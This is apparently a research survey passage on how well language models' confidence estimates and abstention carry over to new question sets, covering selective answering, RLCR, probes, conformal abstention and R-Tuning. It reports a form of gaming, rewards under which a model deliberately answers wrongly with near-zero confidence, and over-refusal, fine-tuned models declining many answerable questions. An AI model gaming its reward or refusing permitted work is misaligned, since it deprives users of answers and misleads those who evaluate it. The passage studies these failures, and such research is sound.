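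The threshold clearly no longer suited NQ-Open, where accuracy fell below it. At a threshold of 0.65, every answer shown had a stated probability above 65%, but only 54.3% of the NQ-Open answers were right. At 0.85, only 66.2% were right. On TriviaQA, 83.8% and 88.7% were right at the same two thresholds.

Terven and colleagues didn't try a refit, but their results suggest how much it could have gained. If the penalty for an error stayed at 0.65 but the system showed only answers with a probability above 0.85, utility on NQ-Open would be 0.043 × (0.662 − 0.65), or about +0.0005, instead of −0.0158. The stricter cutoff would have removed the loss but gained almost nothing. They also tried six cutoffs from 0.60 to 0.95 on a panel of 200 NQ-Open questions, and the risk never fell below 34.9%. With an error penalty of 0.85, answering would not have been worthwhile at any of these cutoffs.

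The ranking may also have become worse, but the evidence is weak. The AUROC for NQ-Open comes from only 349 proposed answers, because the model declined to answer the other questions or gave invalid answers. Perhaps 80 of the 349 were right. With numbers this small, the 95% margin of error on the 0.065 drop is about as large as the drop.

Harder questions could explain most of the rise in risk, without any loss of ranking ability. The original model correctly answered at least 45.7% of the TriviaQA questions and at least 15.0% of the NQ-Open questions, counting only right answers that passed a filter based on its uncalibrated confidence. Based on these minimums, the selector showed about 58% of the right answers on TriviaQA and 10% of the wrong ones. The same percentages on NQ-Open would give a risk of about 39%, close to the actual 43.0%.

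The selector also answered far fewer questions on NQ-Open, so the two risks should be compared at equal coverage. On panels of 200 questions from each dataset, the selector had a risk of 1.6% on TriviaQA at 10.3% coverage, and 34.9% on NQ-Open at 10.5%. This gap is larger than the one in the full results. Some of it comes from the difficulty of NQ-Open, where answering a tenth of the questions without error would have required the selector to find about two thirds of the model's correct answers.

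#### The grading audit

All these figures count an answer as right only if it passed exact match. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses, 75 each from TriviaQA and NQ-Open. ChatGPT proposed a label for each response, and one person checked every label with the reference answers in view. Exact match had marked 62 responses as errors, but the reviewer judged 40 of them to be right, 21 from TriviaQA and 19 from NQ-Open. The reviewer found no wrong answers among those exact match had accepted. These numbers don't give the error rate for the whole test, because the sample deliberately included set proportions of each kind of response.

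Correcting the labels raised the selector's utility on NQ-Open from −0.0120 to −0.0040 (95% interval −0.0152 to +0.0064). The review covered only a small part of the answers, but its corrections removed two thirds of the shortfall. It is no longer clear that the selector did worse than declining everything.

The study's results therefore don't show how much of the drop came from harder questions and how much from stricter grading. The GPT-4 results above show that word matching can be much harsher on Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, than on TriviaQA. The exact-match marks also affected the selector's training and calibration. To separate the causes, a tester could ask people to mark a few hundred randomly chosen NQ-Open answers, then refit the probabilities on half of them and measure utility and AUROC on the other half.

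Terven and colleagues also compared the selector with a simpler filter that used the original model's calibrated confidence. The selector's advantage over this filter carried over to NQ-Open on average, although its advantage over declining every question did not. The selector's utility exceeded the filter's by 0.0183 on TriviaQA, with a 99% interval from 0.0104 to 0.0259, and by 0.0188 on NQ-Open. After the corrections, the advantage was 0.0180 on TriviaQA and between 0.0148 and 0.0158 on NQ-Open, depending on how they counted three unclear answers. Fitting the filter to the selector's 8,000 training labels did not noticeably improve it, so the selector must have learned something that the original confidence score didn't contain.

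#### The reward-training comparisons

The reward followed the threshold rule. The model wrote eight responses to a question at a time, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the others in their group. Terven and colleagues trained four variants, which allowed three comparisons:

| Change | Effect on TriviaQA utility | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compare responses in groups of eight instead of four | +0.008 | −0.023 to +0.034 |
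| Train on each question with all three thresholds instead of one | +0.010 | −0.025 to +0.057 |
| Let the cost of errors follow the stated threshold instead of fixing it at 0.75 | +0.036 | −0.022 to +0.084 |

All three intervals include zero. The last change helped with two seeds (+0.051 and +0.075) but hurt with the third (−0.019). The changes could still be useful, since an improvement of 0.05 from either of the last two changes would fit the data and would be much larger than the selector's advantage over the simpler filter.

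One difficulty comes from the training method itself. If all eight responses are answers, each one's score includes the same deduction *t*, where *t* is the threshold. Subtracting the average of the other responses cancels it:

(*c*ᵢ − *t*) − average of (*c*ⱼ − *t*) = *c*ᵢ − average of *c*ⱼ

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model then learns nothing directly about the cost of errors from that question. It needs a mixture of answers and abstentions in the group. Terven and colleagues don't claim that this explains the differences between seeds.

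The threshold in the prompt also had little effect on the models. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage on TriviaQA by 2.03 percentage points in the variant whose error penalty followed the threshold, and by 2.23 points in the variant with a fixed penalty. Tying the penalty to the threshold therefore didn't make the model more responsive to the threshold. All four variants had negative utility on NQ-Open, from −0.0225 to −0.0769.

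### What a small drop means

A score can worsen only slightly even when the selector fails seriously. In Terven and colleagues' study, the selector's Brier score rose from 0.154 on TriviaQA to 0.172 on NQ-Open, while its risk tripled. The Brier score depends partly on how many answers are right. A selector that gave every answer the same probability, equal to the overall accuracy, would score about 0.25 on TriviaQA and 0.17 or 0.18 on NQ-Open. The selector's probabilities were therefore far better than a constant on TriviaQA but hardly better on NQ-Open.

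Utility can also stay nearly level because the model answers almost nothing. At a threshold of 0.85, the simpler filter's utility fell from +0.00015 to −0.0017, while the selector's fell from +0.0078 to −0.0082. But the filter answered only two of the 2,000 TriviaQA questions and one of the 500 NQ-Open questions. A model that declines every question shows no drop, so a tester should report coverage alongside any claim that performance held up.

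Risk can stay the same even when the filter gets much worse at catching errors, if the questions also get easier. The filter in the earlier example let through 60% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and had a risk of 14% when half of the model's answers were right. Suppose the new questions are easier, so that 80 of 100 answers are right, but the filter now lets through 40% of the wrong ones. It lets through 48 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so the risk is still 14%.

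A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be large. To claim that abstention carried over, a tester should set the largest acceptable drop in advance, then check that the whole confidence interval stays within that limit. If the limit is 0.03 and the estimated drop is 0.01 with an interval from −0.02 to 0.04, the test is inconclusive.

Even a precise result applies only to the kind of shift tested. If Terven and colleagues had found no drop between their two sets of answerable questions, the selector could still have approved an answer to a question with a false premise.

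## How well confidence estimates carry over to new prompts

A threshold set on familiar questions works equally well on new ones only if the confidence score keeps both its ranking quality (measured by AUROC) and its calibration (measured by ECE). On NQ-Open, the TriviaQA selector's probabilities were clearly too high, though its ranking quality may not have dropped.

### Tests from 2020 to 2022

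In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied BERT, a small language model that answers a question by picking out words from a passage. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets. The model got 81% of SQuAD questions right, but only 18% to 48% of the others. They then measured how many questions in the mixture it could answer while staying 80% accurate.

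With the model's own probability as the confidence score, coverage was 48.2%. The problem was that the same score corresponded to different accuracy on different datasets. When the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% on the new datasets, so any single threshold was either too strict for SQuAD or too lax for the new datasets.

They also trained a calibrator, a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from seven numbers: the model's five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. Trained only on SQuAD examples, the calibrator raised coverage to 53.7%. Coverage rose to 56.1% when half of the training examples came from another dataset that was not the one used in the test. A perfect ranking would have reached 74.9%. Training on one kind of unfamiliar question therefore helped with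 another, especially when the two were similar. Training on either TriviaQA or SearchQA, which both use snippets of web pages as passages, helped with the other, but no dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

The calibrator's advantage nearly vanished when all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all from a new dataset. The model's own probabilities ranked answers well enough within one source but were hard to compare across sources. Calculating AUROC separately for each dataset hides this problem, which matters for the later studies below. Neither score helped much in spotting unanswerable questions. On a version of SQuAD that includes them, thresholds on the two scores gave 53.1% and 54.0% correct responses, against 48.9% for always choosing the more common kind of response.

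*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* trained GPT-3 to write its confidence after its answer. The training set had about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems with GPT-3's own answers. The target confidence for each problem was the share of problems of the same type that GPT-3 got right. The researchers compared the trained model's confidence estimates with the single confidence value that scored best on the training set.

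One test set had questions with several acceptable answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. GPT-3 found these much easier than the training problems, with a median accuracy of 65% against 21%. Its stated confidence was too low, but its Brier score of 0.220 was still far better than the constant's 0.341. On multiplication and division, the constant had a similar Brier score to GPT-3 (0.153 against 0.155) and a smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy (0.085 against 0.190), but only because overall accuracy had hardly changed from training. A method based on the probability GPT-3 gave to the word "True" after its answer did worse than stated confidence on the easier questions, with a Brier score of 0.337, but better on multiplication and division, with 0.117.

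In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict the probability that they would answer a question correctly, before proposing an answer. The predictions partly generalised to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated on them. The predicted probabilities also rose when the prompt included relevant source material, which suggests that they depended on more than the question's subject.

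Later researchers have mostly built on these methods by using reinforcement learning to train a model to state its confidence, or by estimating confidence from the model's activations with a probe.

### RLCR: a reward for calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it and ends with a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

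*R* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 loses only 0.01.

To see why this reward favours honest confidence, suppose the answer has a probability *p* of being right. The expected reward is

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

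The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and negative otherwise, so the best confidence to state is the true probability. The reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. The model never gains by giving an answer it can easily predict is wrong.

The reward also equals twice the utility averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, according to the formula that links utility to the Brier score. RLCR therefore trains a model for every threshold at once, without stating one in the prompt.

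Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs. Answering it properly required two particular paragraphs, and the researchers had removed both from a third of the questions and one from another third. They tested the model on standard HotpotQA, where both paragraphs are present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics. They compared RLCR with ordinary reward training, which rewards only right answers, and with classifiers that estimate confidence for the model trained that way:

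| Source of confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, new datasets | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second language model as classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| The same, with a linear probe | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

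The classifier in the third row is the version trained with the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions.

#### How it can both generalise and degrade

Whether RLCR generalises or degrades depends on what it is compared with. On the new datasets, its calibration error is about half that of the untrained model (0.21 against 0.40) and less than half that of ordinary reward training (0.46), so RLCR training on HotpotQA improved confidence estimates on other datasets too. However, RLCR's calibration error is seven times as large on the new datasets as on HotpotQA, although its AUROC is almost the same.

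Utility averaged over all thresholds gives a more practical comparison. RLCR's average utility falls only from about 0.21 on HotpotQA to 0.18 on the new datasets, while that of ordinary reward training falls from 0.13 to 0.04. Most of the benefit survives on average, but the results for individual datasets vary a lot:

| Dataset | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant equal to the accuracy |
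|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Calibration was worst on the easiest dataset, CommonsenseQA, where the model was mostly underconfident, and on the hardest, SimpleQA, where it was mostly overconfident. The model was right 91.3% of the time on CommonsenseQA, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of the ECE of 0.30, and the rest must be underconfidence. On SimpleQA, underconfidence can account for at most 0.12 of the ECE of 0.34. If nearly all the error on each dataset was in one direction, the model's average confidence was about 61% on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SimpleQA, a drop of only 15 points when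 accuracy fell by 79.

Lowering RLCR's confidence would help on SimpleQA but make CommonsenseQA worse, so a developer can't fix it with one correction for all new questions. With an unchanged threshold, the model would give too many wrong answers on SimpleQA and abstain too often on CommonsenseQA. On SimpleQA, RLCR's utility averaged over all thresholds is about −0.06, which is worse than declining every question.

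The last column of the table shows the Brier score from giving every answer in a dataset the same confidence, equal to the accuracy on that dataset. RLCR clearly beats this baseline only on TriviaQA. The comparison is harsh, since nobody knows the accuracy on a new dataset in advance, but it shows how much of the remaining error comes from misjudging a dataset's overall difficulty.

An overconfident model can also have a low ECE if the dataset is easy. The model with ordinary reward training had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, far better than RLCR's 0.30, because it gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 100% and most of its answers were correct. On each of the six datasets, its ECE matched its error rate.

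#### Whether ranking really stayed the same

Whether AUROC looks nearly constant depends on which version of HotpotQA is the baseline. On held-out questions from the modified version, which matches the training data, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.08. Its AUROC fell from there to 0.68 on the new datasets. Part of this drop probably comes from the modified test, where missing paragraphs make it easy to recognise questions the model may get wrong.

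Damani and colleagues also graded the datasets differently. They used exact match for HotpotQA, in both training and testing, and a language model for TriviaQA, SimpleQA, CommonsenseQA and GPQA. If exact match rejected some correct answers in training, the trained model learned to state lower confidence than its accuracy under a more lenient grader would justify.

Stable ranking with worse calibration is one possible outcome of RLCR, but other models and training data gave different results. With OLMo-2-7B, AUROC rose from 0.58 on HotpotQA to 0.65 on the new datasets, although ECE also rose, from 0.09 to 0.20. With Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.71 and ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.17. Training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics instead made both measures worse on other subjects, with AUROC falling from 0.67 to 0.60 and ECE rising from 0.10 to 0.25.

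The reward mattered more than the written discussion of uncertainty. Removing that discussion at test time raised RLCR's ECE on the new datasets from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding it to the model trained with the ordinary reward lowered that model's ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Small changes to the reward can remove a model's incentive to answer honestly. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined rewards of the form *f*(*q*) for a right answer and *g*(*q*) for a wrong one. Some of these rewards give a model an incentive to answer badly on purpose and state a confidence near zero.

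If the weight of RLCR's calibration term is doubled, the expected reward for an honest attempt is *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), or *p*(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the model's chance of being right. This is negative whenever *p* is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns zero, so the model does better to give one on any question it is more likely than not to get wrong. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score, another standard measure of probability forecasts, raises this break-even point to about 65%.

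Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed and measured its accuracy on easy and hard questions:

| Reward | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| RLCR's reward | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Calibration term doubled | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic score | 20.2% | 2.0% |

As the theory predicts, the doubled calibration term did proportionally more damage on hard questions, and the logarithmic score did more damage than the doubled term. The model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. This reply earns reward even when the model has a fair chance of answering correctly, so it isn't necessarily a sign of learned abstention.

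Damani and colleagues tried the logarithmic score on a larger model and found no such collapse in accuracy. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 59.5%, against 62.1% with the Brier term, so the incentive to give up doesn't always lead a model to do so. But when they rewarded only calibration, accuracy fell to zero while calibration was perfect. An out-of-distribution calibration score therefore means little without the accuracy on the same questions.

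The choice of reward can also raise or lower confidence. RLCR's reward penalises overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size equally. Tan and colleagues constructed rewards that penalise one more than the other, and these mostly shifted the models' confidence as intended. A developer who expects harder questions after release could try a reward that penalises overconfidence more. However, Tan and colleagues' main experiments tested models on the same kinds of data they had trained on. The RLCR results also suggest that lowering confidence on all questions would worsen underconfidence on easy datasets.

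### A narrow range of stated confidence

RLCR's confidence may have differed too little between easy and hard datasets because models start out using only a few confidence values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked three models for their confidence on mathematics problems before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same high values as right ones.

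Reinforcement learning has trouble correcting this because it learns only from responses the model actually produces. Suppose the model states the confidence value *cᵢ* with probability *πᵢ*, and stating it would earn an average reward of *uᵢ*. If *J* is the average reward over all the values, training pushes the score that controls *cᵢ* by

*πᵢ*(*uᵢ* − *J*)

Reinforcement learning only slightly reinforces a confidence value that the model states once in a thousand responses, however good that value would be. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training, but AUROC didn't improve and the model kept using few distinct values. Accuracy fell by 39.1% from an easier mathematics test to a harder one, while average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

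Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They drew 50 responses to each question and gave each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model got 40% of its attempts right, a correct answer had a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. They then selected equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that the training covered the whole range. All the responses were used to train the model's confidence, but only the correct ones were used to train its reasoning.

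They trained on mathematics and tested on eight other datasets, most of them factual questions:

| Method | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, new datasets | ECE, mathematics | ECE, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

Ranking got considerably worse with every method here, unlike in the HotpotQA experiment. Adding CalibSFT to RLCR cut calibration error on the new datasets by about two fifths but improved ranking by only two points. CalibSFT alone lowered AUROC there from the untrained model's 0.66 to 0.61. A wider range of confidence values therefore helps the model match its confidence to the difficulty of a new dataset, but does much less to help it tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

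### Why some probes transfer and others don't

Probes have produced some of the most conflicting results. In the RLCR study, the linear probe's ECE rose from 0.10 on HotpotQA to 0.38 on the new datasets. But Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Quit* that a probe transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems.

The probe is a small neural network that reads the model's final layer after every token and estimates the chance that the finished answer will be right. The system stops generating as soon as the estimate falls below a threshold. Probes for Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B were trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on OlympiadBench, which has competition problems. Both models had an accuracy of 87% to 88% on GSM8K. On OlympiadBench, accuracy was 16% for Phi-3-mini and 43% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

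The system was first trained and tested on OlympiadBench problems. With a threshold that made it abstain on 90% of problems, it answered 64% of the rest correctly with Phi-3-mini and 91% with Qwen, while the best alternatives reached 34% and 75%. A probe trained on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer from OlympiadBench to GSM8K was slightly worse, but still beat every alternative method.

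These results don't contradict the RLCR study, because the two studies measured different things. Davidov and colleagues reported accuracy at a given abstention rate, which depends only on how the probe ranks problems. Their evidence shows that the ranking transfers, but not that an estimate of 70% still matches an observed rate of 70%. They noted that the estimates could be miscalibrated and corrected them before an analysis that depended on the estimates' exact values.

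The probe in the RLCR study ranked answers poorly even on HotpotQA, where its AUROC was 0.55, so it had little ranking ability to lose on the new datasets, where its AUROC was 0.53. Its ECE on HotpotQA was low because its estimates were roughly right on average. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE was 0.81 although the model was right 91% of the time, so the probe must have given most answers very low confidence. This shows how badly a weak probe's calibration can fail on new data, but it is little evidence about probes that work well on familiar data.

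The shifts also differed, since both of Davidov and colleagues' datasets were mathematical, while the RLCR probe was trained on questions that required reading several paragraphs and tested on trivia, science and mathematics. Even a good probe can lose some of its ranking ability when the subject changes, as Seo and colleagues' probe did.

#### A probe whose scale also transferred

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested calibration as well as ranking. They fitted a linear probe to activations just before the model's answer, after it had finished reasoning. The probe learned from 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and they then applied it unchanged to three other sets of factual questions. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

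| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (training source) | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-Open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

On EntityQuestions, the probe's calibration stayed the same even though accuracy fell by 46 points. The SimpleQA Verified result is weaker evidence that calibration carries over, because a constant confidence of zero would have had an ECE of 0.066, slightly better than the probe's 0.075. On mathematics problems, the probe still tended to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones, but its confidence values no longer matched the actual accuracy.

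The studies suggest that a probe's calibration can transfer between datasets of short factual questions, but that calibration tends to be the first thing to fail when the task changes more. The choice of layer may also matter. Xi and colleagues got the best results from layers about 60% to 65% of the way through the model, and performance on new datasets declined towards the final layers. The RLCR probe used the final layer. But Davidov and colleagues did too, so the choice of layer can't be the whole explanation.

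Even a well-calibrated probe may be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than its AUROC suggests. Xi and colleagues' probe predicted well which questions the model could answer, but its AUROC was only about 0.65 when they compared right and wrong answers to the same question. On multiple-choice questions, it also gave an average confidence of 0.67 to wrong answers that the model gave regardless of the order of the options. Even if a probe performs well, the information it uses may not affect whether the model answers or abstains.

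### Teaching a model to state the probe's confidence

Users who can see only a model's text can't apply a probe. Xi and colleagues therefore used theirs to create training data, in four steps:

1. The model answers each TriviaQA question 20 times, with its reasoning and a stated confidence.
2. The probe scores each response, and its score replaces every confidence figure in the text.
3. Another language model checks that the wording still fits the new figure. It rejects a response that calls an answer "definitely true" and then gives it 35%, for example.
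4. The researchers fine-tune the base version of the model (the version before instruction training) on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

The trained Qwen3-14B no longer needed the probe. They compared it with other ways of improving the stated confidence:

| Method | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, three new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Rescaled to fit TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 |
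| Trained on the question's success rate | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| Trained on the probe's score for each response | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| Trained on the probe's average score for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 |

Rescaling, which replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at about that level on TriviaQA, was nearly perfectly calibrated on in-distribution questions. On out-of-distribution questions, its ECE was more than twice that of training on the probe's scores. A tester who measured only in-distribution ECE would have ranked rescaling among the best methods.

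Training on success rates resembles the 2022 experiment with GPT-3, except that the rate is for the individual question instead of the type of problem. Success rates are a more accurate guide than the probe to how often the model gets each training question right. Xi and colleagues suggest that success rates make worse training targets because they vary partly for reasons that the model's activations don't reflect, so the model can memorise this variation for the training questions but can't work it out for new ones. Their experiment supports this explanation: when they kept the same success-rate values but reassigned them to questions in the order of the probe's scores, ECE on the new datasets fell from about 0.23 to 0.145.

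Ranking transferred much less well than calibration. The model trained on each response's probe score had an AUROC of 0.93 on TriviaQA, but averaged 0.78 on the new datasets. RLCR showed the reverse on HotpotQA, where ranking stayed stable and calibration worsened most. Another method, ConfTuner, which trains only the final confidence figure, ranked answers better on the new datasets (AUROC 0.82) but had a slightly higher ECE (0.125). Which method is better depends on whether the developer can refit a threshold on the new data.

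### What conformal abstention guarantees

The results so far are measurements on particular datasets, whereas conformal methods offer a mathematical guarantee about error rates. Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) applied a conformal method to language models in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. They sampled several answers to each question, used the model itself to judge how similar the answers were, and treated agreement as confidence. They chose the threshold for abstaining using labelled questions.

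The basic procedure works with any confidence score. Suppose the developer has *n* labelled calibration questions and wants at most a share *α* of future questions to lead to a wrong answer. An abstention doesn't count as an error. The developer chooses the lowest confidence threshold for which

(wrong answers shown + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

With 99 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold can let through at most four wrong answers. The calculation adds one error in case the model also gets the next question wrong, which would make five out of 100.

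The proof compares this threshold with the one the developer would choose if they could also see the outcome for the new question. That hypothetical threshold is the lowest that lets through at most *α*(*n* + 1) wrong answers on all *n* + 1 questions. The real threshold is at least as strict, because the developer chooses it by counting the new question as an error. If the questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new question is as likely as any other to be an error. Its chance of being one is therefore at most *α* under the hypothetical threshold, and no higher under the real one.

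The argument relies on exchangeability at the step where the new question is assumed to be no more likely than the others to produce an error. Questions drawn at random from the same source are exchangeable. If the calibration questions come from TriviaQA and the new one from NQ-Open, however, they are not exchangeable, because the new question is probably harder. In the earlier confidence-filter example, harder questions raised the share of all questions that led to a visible error from 5% to 8%. This would exceed a 5% limit, even though the filter treats right and wrong answers exactly as before.

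A weaker guarantee holds for any shift. The error rate on new data is at most *α* + *d*, where *d* is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two sources. But if a classifier can reliably tell which source a question came from, as it often can when two datasets differ in style, *d* is close to 1 and the bound allows an error rate of up to 100%.

The guarantee has two further limitations, even when the data are exchangeable. It covers the average over all questions, so if the calibration data are half familiar and half unfamiliar, error rates of 2% on the familiar half and 8% on the unfamiliar half would satisfy a 5% limit. It also measures errors as a share of all questions, whereas selective risk measures them as a share of answered questions. Nearly half of the TriviaQA selector's answers on NQ-Open were wrong, but it answered so few questions that it would have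 met a 5% limit, with errors on only about 4% of all NQ-Open questions.

A developer can restore the guarantee for a new source by choosing the threshold again on labelled questions from that source. The new threshold controls errors there even if the confidence score is badly calibrated, because the proof doesn't require the score to be a probability. If the score also ranks answers poorly, the system has to decline most questions to stay within the error limit.

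## Abstention taught from written examples

A developer can fine-tune a model on written examples that show when to decline, instead of setting a confidence threshold. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) concluded that declining learned this way is a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task. Later studies found that some models had instead learned to decline prompts with certain words or topics.

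### How R-Tuning works

R-Tuning is an early version of what became the usual recipe:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set once, and compare its answers with the reference answers.
2. Label each question "sure" if the model got it right and "unsure" if it got it wrong.
3. Turn each question into a training example that contains the question, the correct answer, a follow-up asking whether the model is sure, and the reply "I am sure" or "I am unsure".
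4. Fine-tune the model to produce the answer and the statement of certainty.

After training with the main version of R-Tuning, the model answers every new question and then labels its answer "sure" or "unsure". Its confidence score combines the probability of the word "sure" with the probability of the answer. In a variant called R-Tuning-R, the target reply to each "unsure" training question is one of 16 phrases such as "The answer is unknown", so the model learns to decline to answer.

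### Results on new subjects

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on half of the subjects in ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and tested them on the other half. They did the same with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Their main score was average precision (AP). To calculate it, they ranked the answers by confidence and averaged the accuracy of the answers accepted so far, each time the list reached another right one. A high AP requires both accurate answers and a good ranking. The results on new subjects, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers, were:

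| Model | ParaRel, R-Tuning | ParaRel, ordinary | MMLU, R-Tuning | MMLU, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.4 | 68.4 | 24.8 | 26.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 74.6 | 78.1 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 77.3 | 64.1 | 77.4 | 67.4 |

R-Tuning did better in four of the six comparisons and was 3.6 points better on average across all six. The average advantage came entirely from the largest model. On the two smaller models, R-Tuning was 0.4 points worse on average.

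R-Tuning's AP was 93 to 94 on familiar ParaRel subjects and 17 to 24 points lower on new ones. Harder questions explain part of the drop, since the accuracy of the ordinarily fine-tuned models also fell a lot. On MMLU, the new subjects happened to be easier for the two larger models, and their AP rose.

The results for R-Tuning-R show more directly whether abstention carried over. Zhang and colleagues report how many questions it answered, and how often the original model had been right on those questions and on the whole test. These figures are enough to calculate which questions it declined on ParaRel:

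| Model | Declined when the original was wrong: familiar subjects | New subjects | Declined when the original was right: familiar subjects | New subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 80% | 69% | 12% | 37% |
| LLaMA-7B | 80% | 84% | 16% | 49% |
| LLaMA-13B | 84% | 86% | 17% | 40% |

On new subjects, the two larger models still declined about 85% of the questions the original model had got wrong. But all three models also declined far more of the questions the original had got right. The gap between the two rates shrank from 65–68 points to 32–46, so the models kept between half and two thirds of their ability to choose what to decline. LLaMA-7B answered fewer questions (28% instead of 44%), yet its selective risk rose from 14% to 30%.

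The loss fits Seo and colleagues' later finding that error predictors trained on ParaRel relied largely on which subjects the model was bad at. R-Tuning may have taught its models to do something similar, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test how well the question text alone predicted the labels.

Calibration carried over fairly well in another variant, R-Tuning-U, which asked the model each question ten times and labelled the half with the least consistent answers "unsure". With LLaMA-7B, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 on familiar ParaRel subjects to 0.13 on new ones, and was 0.09 on MMLU. On the same tests, ECE was between 0.21 and 0.27 for a comparison method that used ordinary fine-tuning and took agreement among ten answers as the confidence.

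### The evidence for a meta-skill

Zhang and colleagues based the "meta-skill" claim mainly on a second experiment, in which they trained models on a mixture of five datasets and tested them on a sixth, HaluEval. R-Tuning's AP on HaluEval was 1.0 to 4.6 points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning. The gain was small, and HaluEval was not very different from the training data. For example, HaluEval includes a question about which of two tennis players won more Grand Slam titles, and HotpotQA, one of the five training sets, includes one about which of two magazines started first. On MMLU, another of the training sets, R-Tuning scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning with all three models, by almost ten points in one case.

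R-Tuning models declined 87% to 99% of questions that nobody can answer, such as why mice can catch cats or how long an invented animal lives, compared with 1% to 35% for models given ordinary fine-tuning. The test had no answerable controls, because Zhang and colleagues used the 1,032 unanswerable questions in SelfAware and left out the 2,337 answerable ones. Some of the high refusal rates could therefore reflect a general tendency to decline. On new ParaRel subjects, for example, the R-Tuning-R version of LLaMA-7B declined 72% of the questions, although all of them have answers. Without that tendency, the results would be impressive transfer to a new reason for abstaining, provided the models had learned only from factual questions they got wrong.

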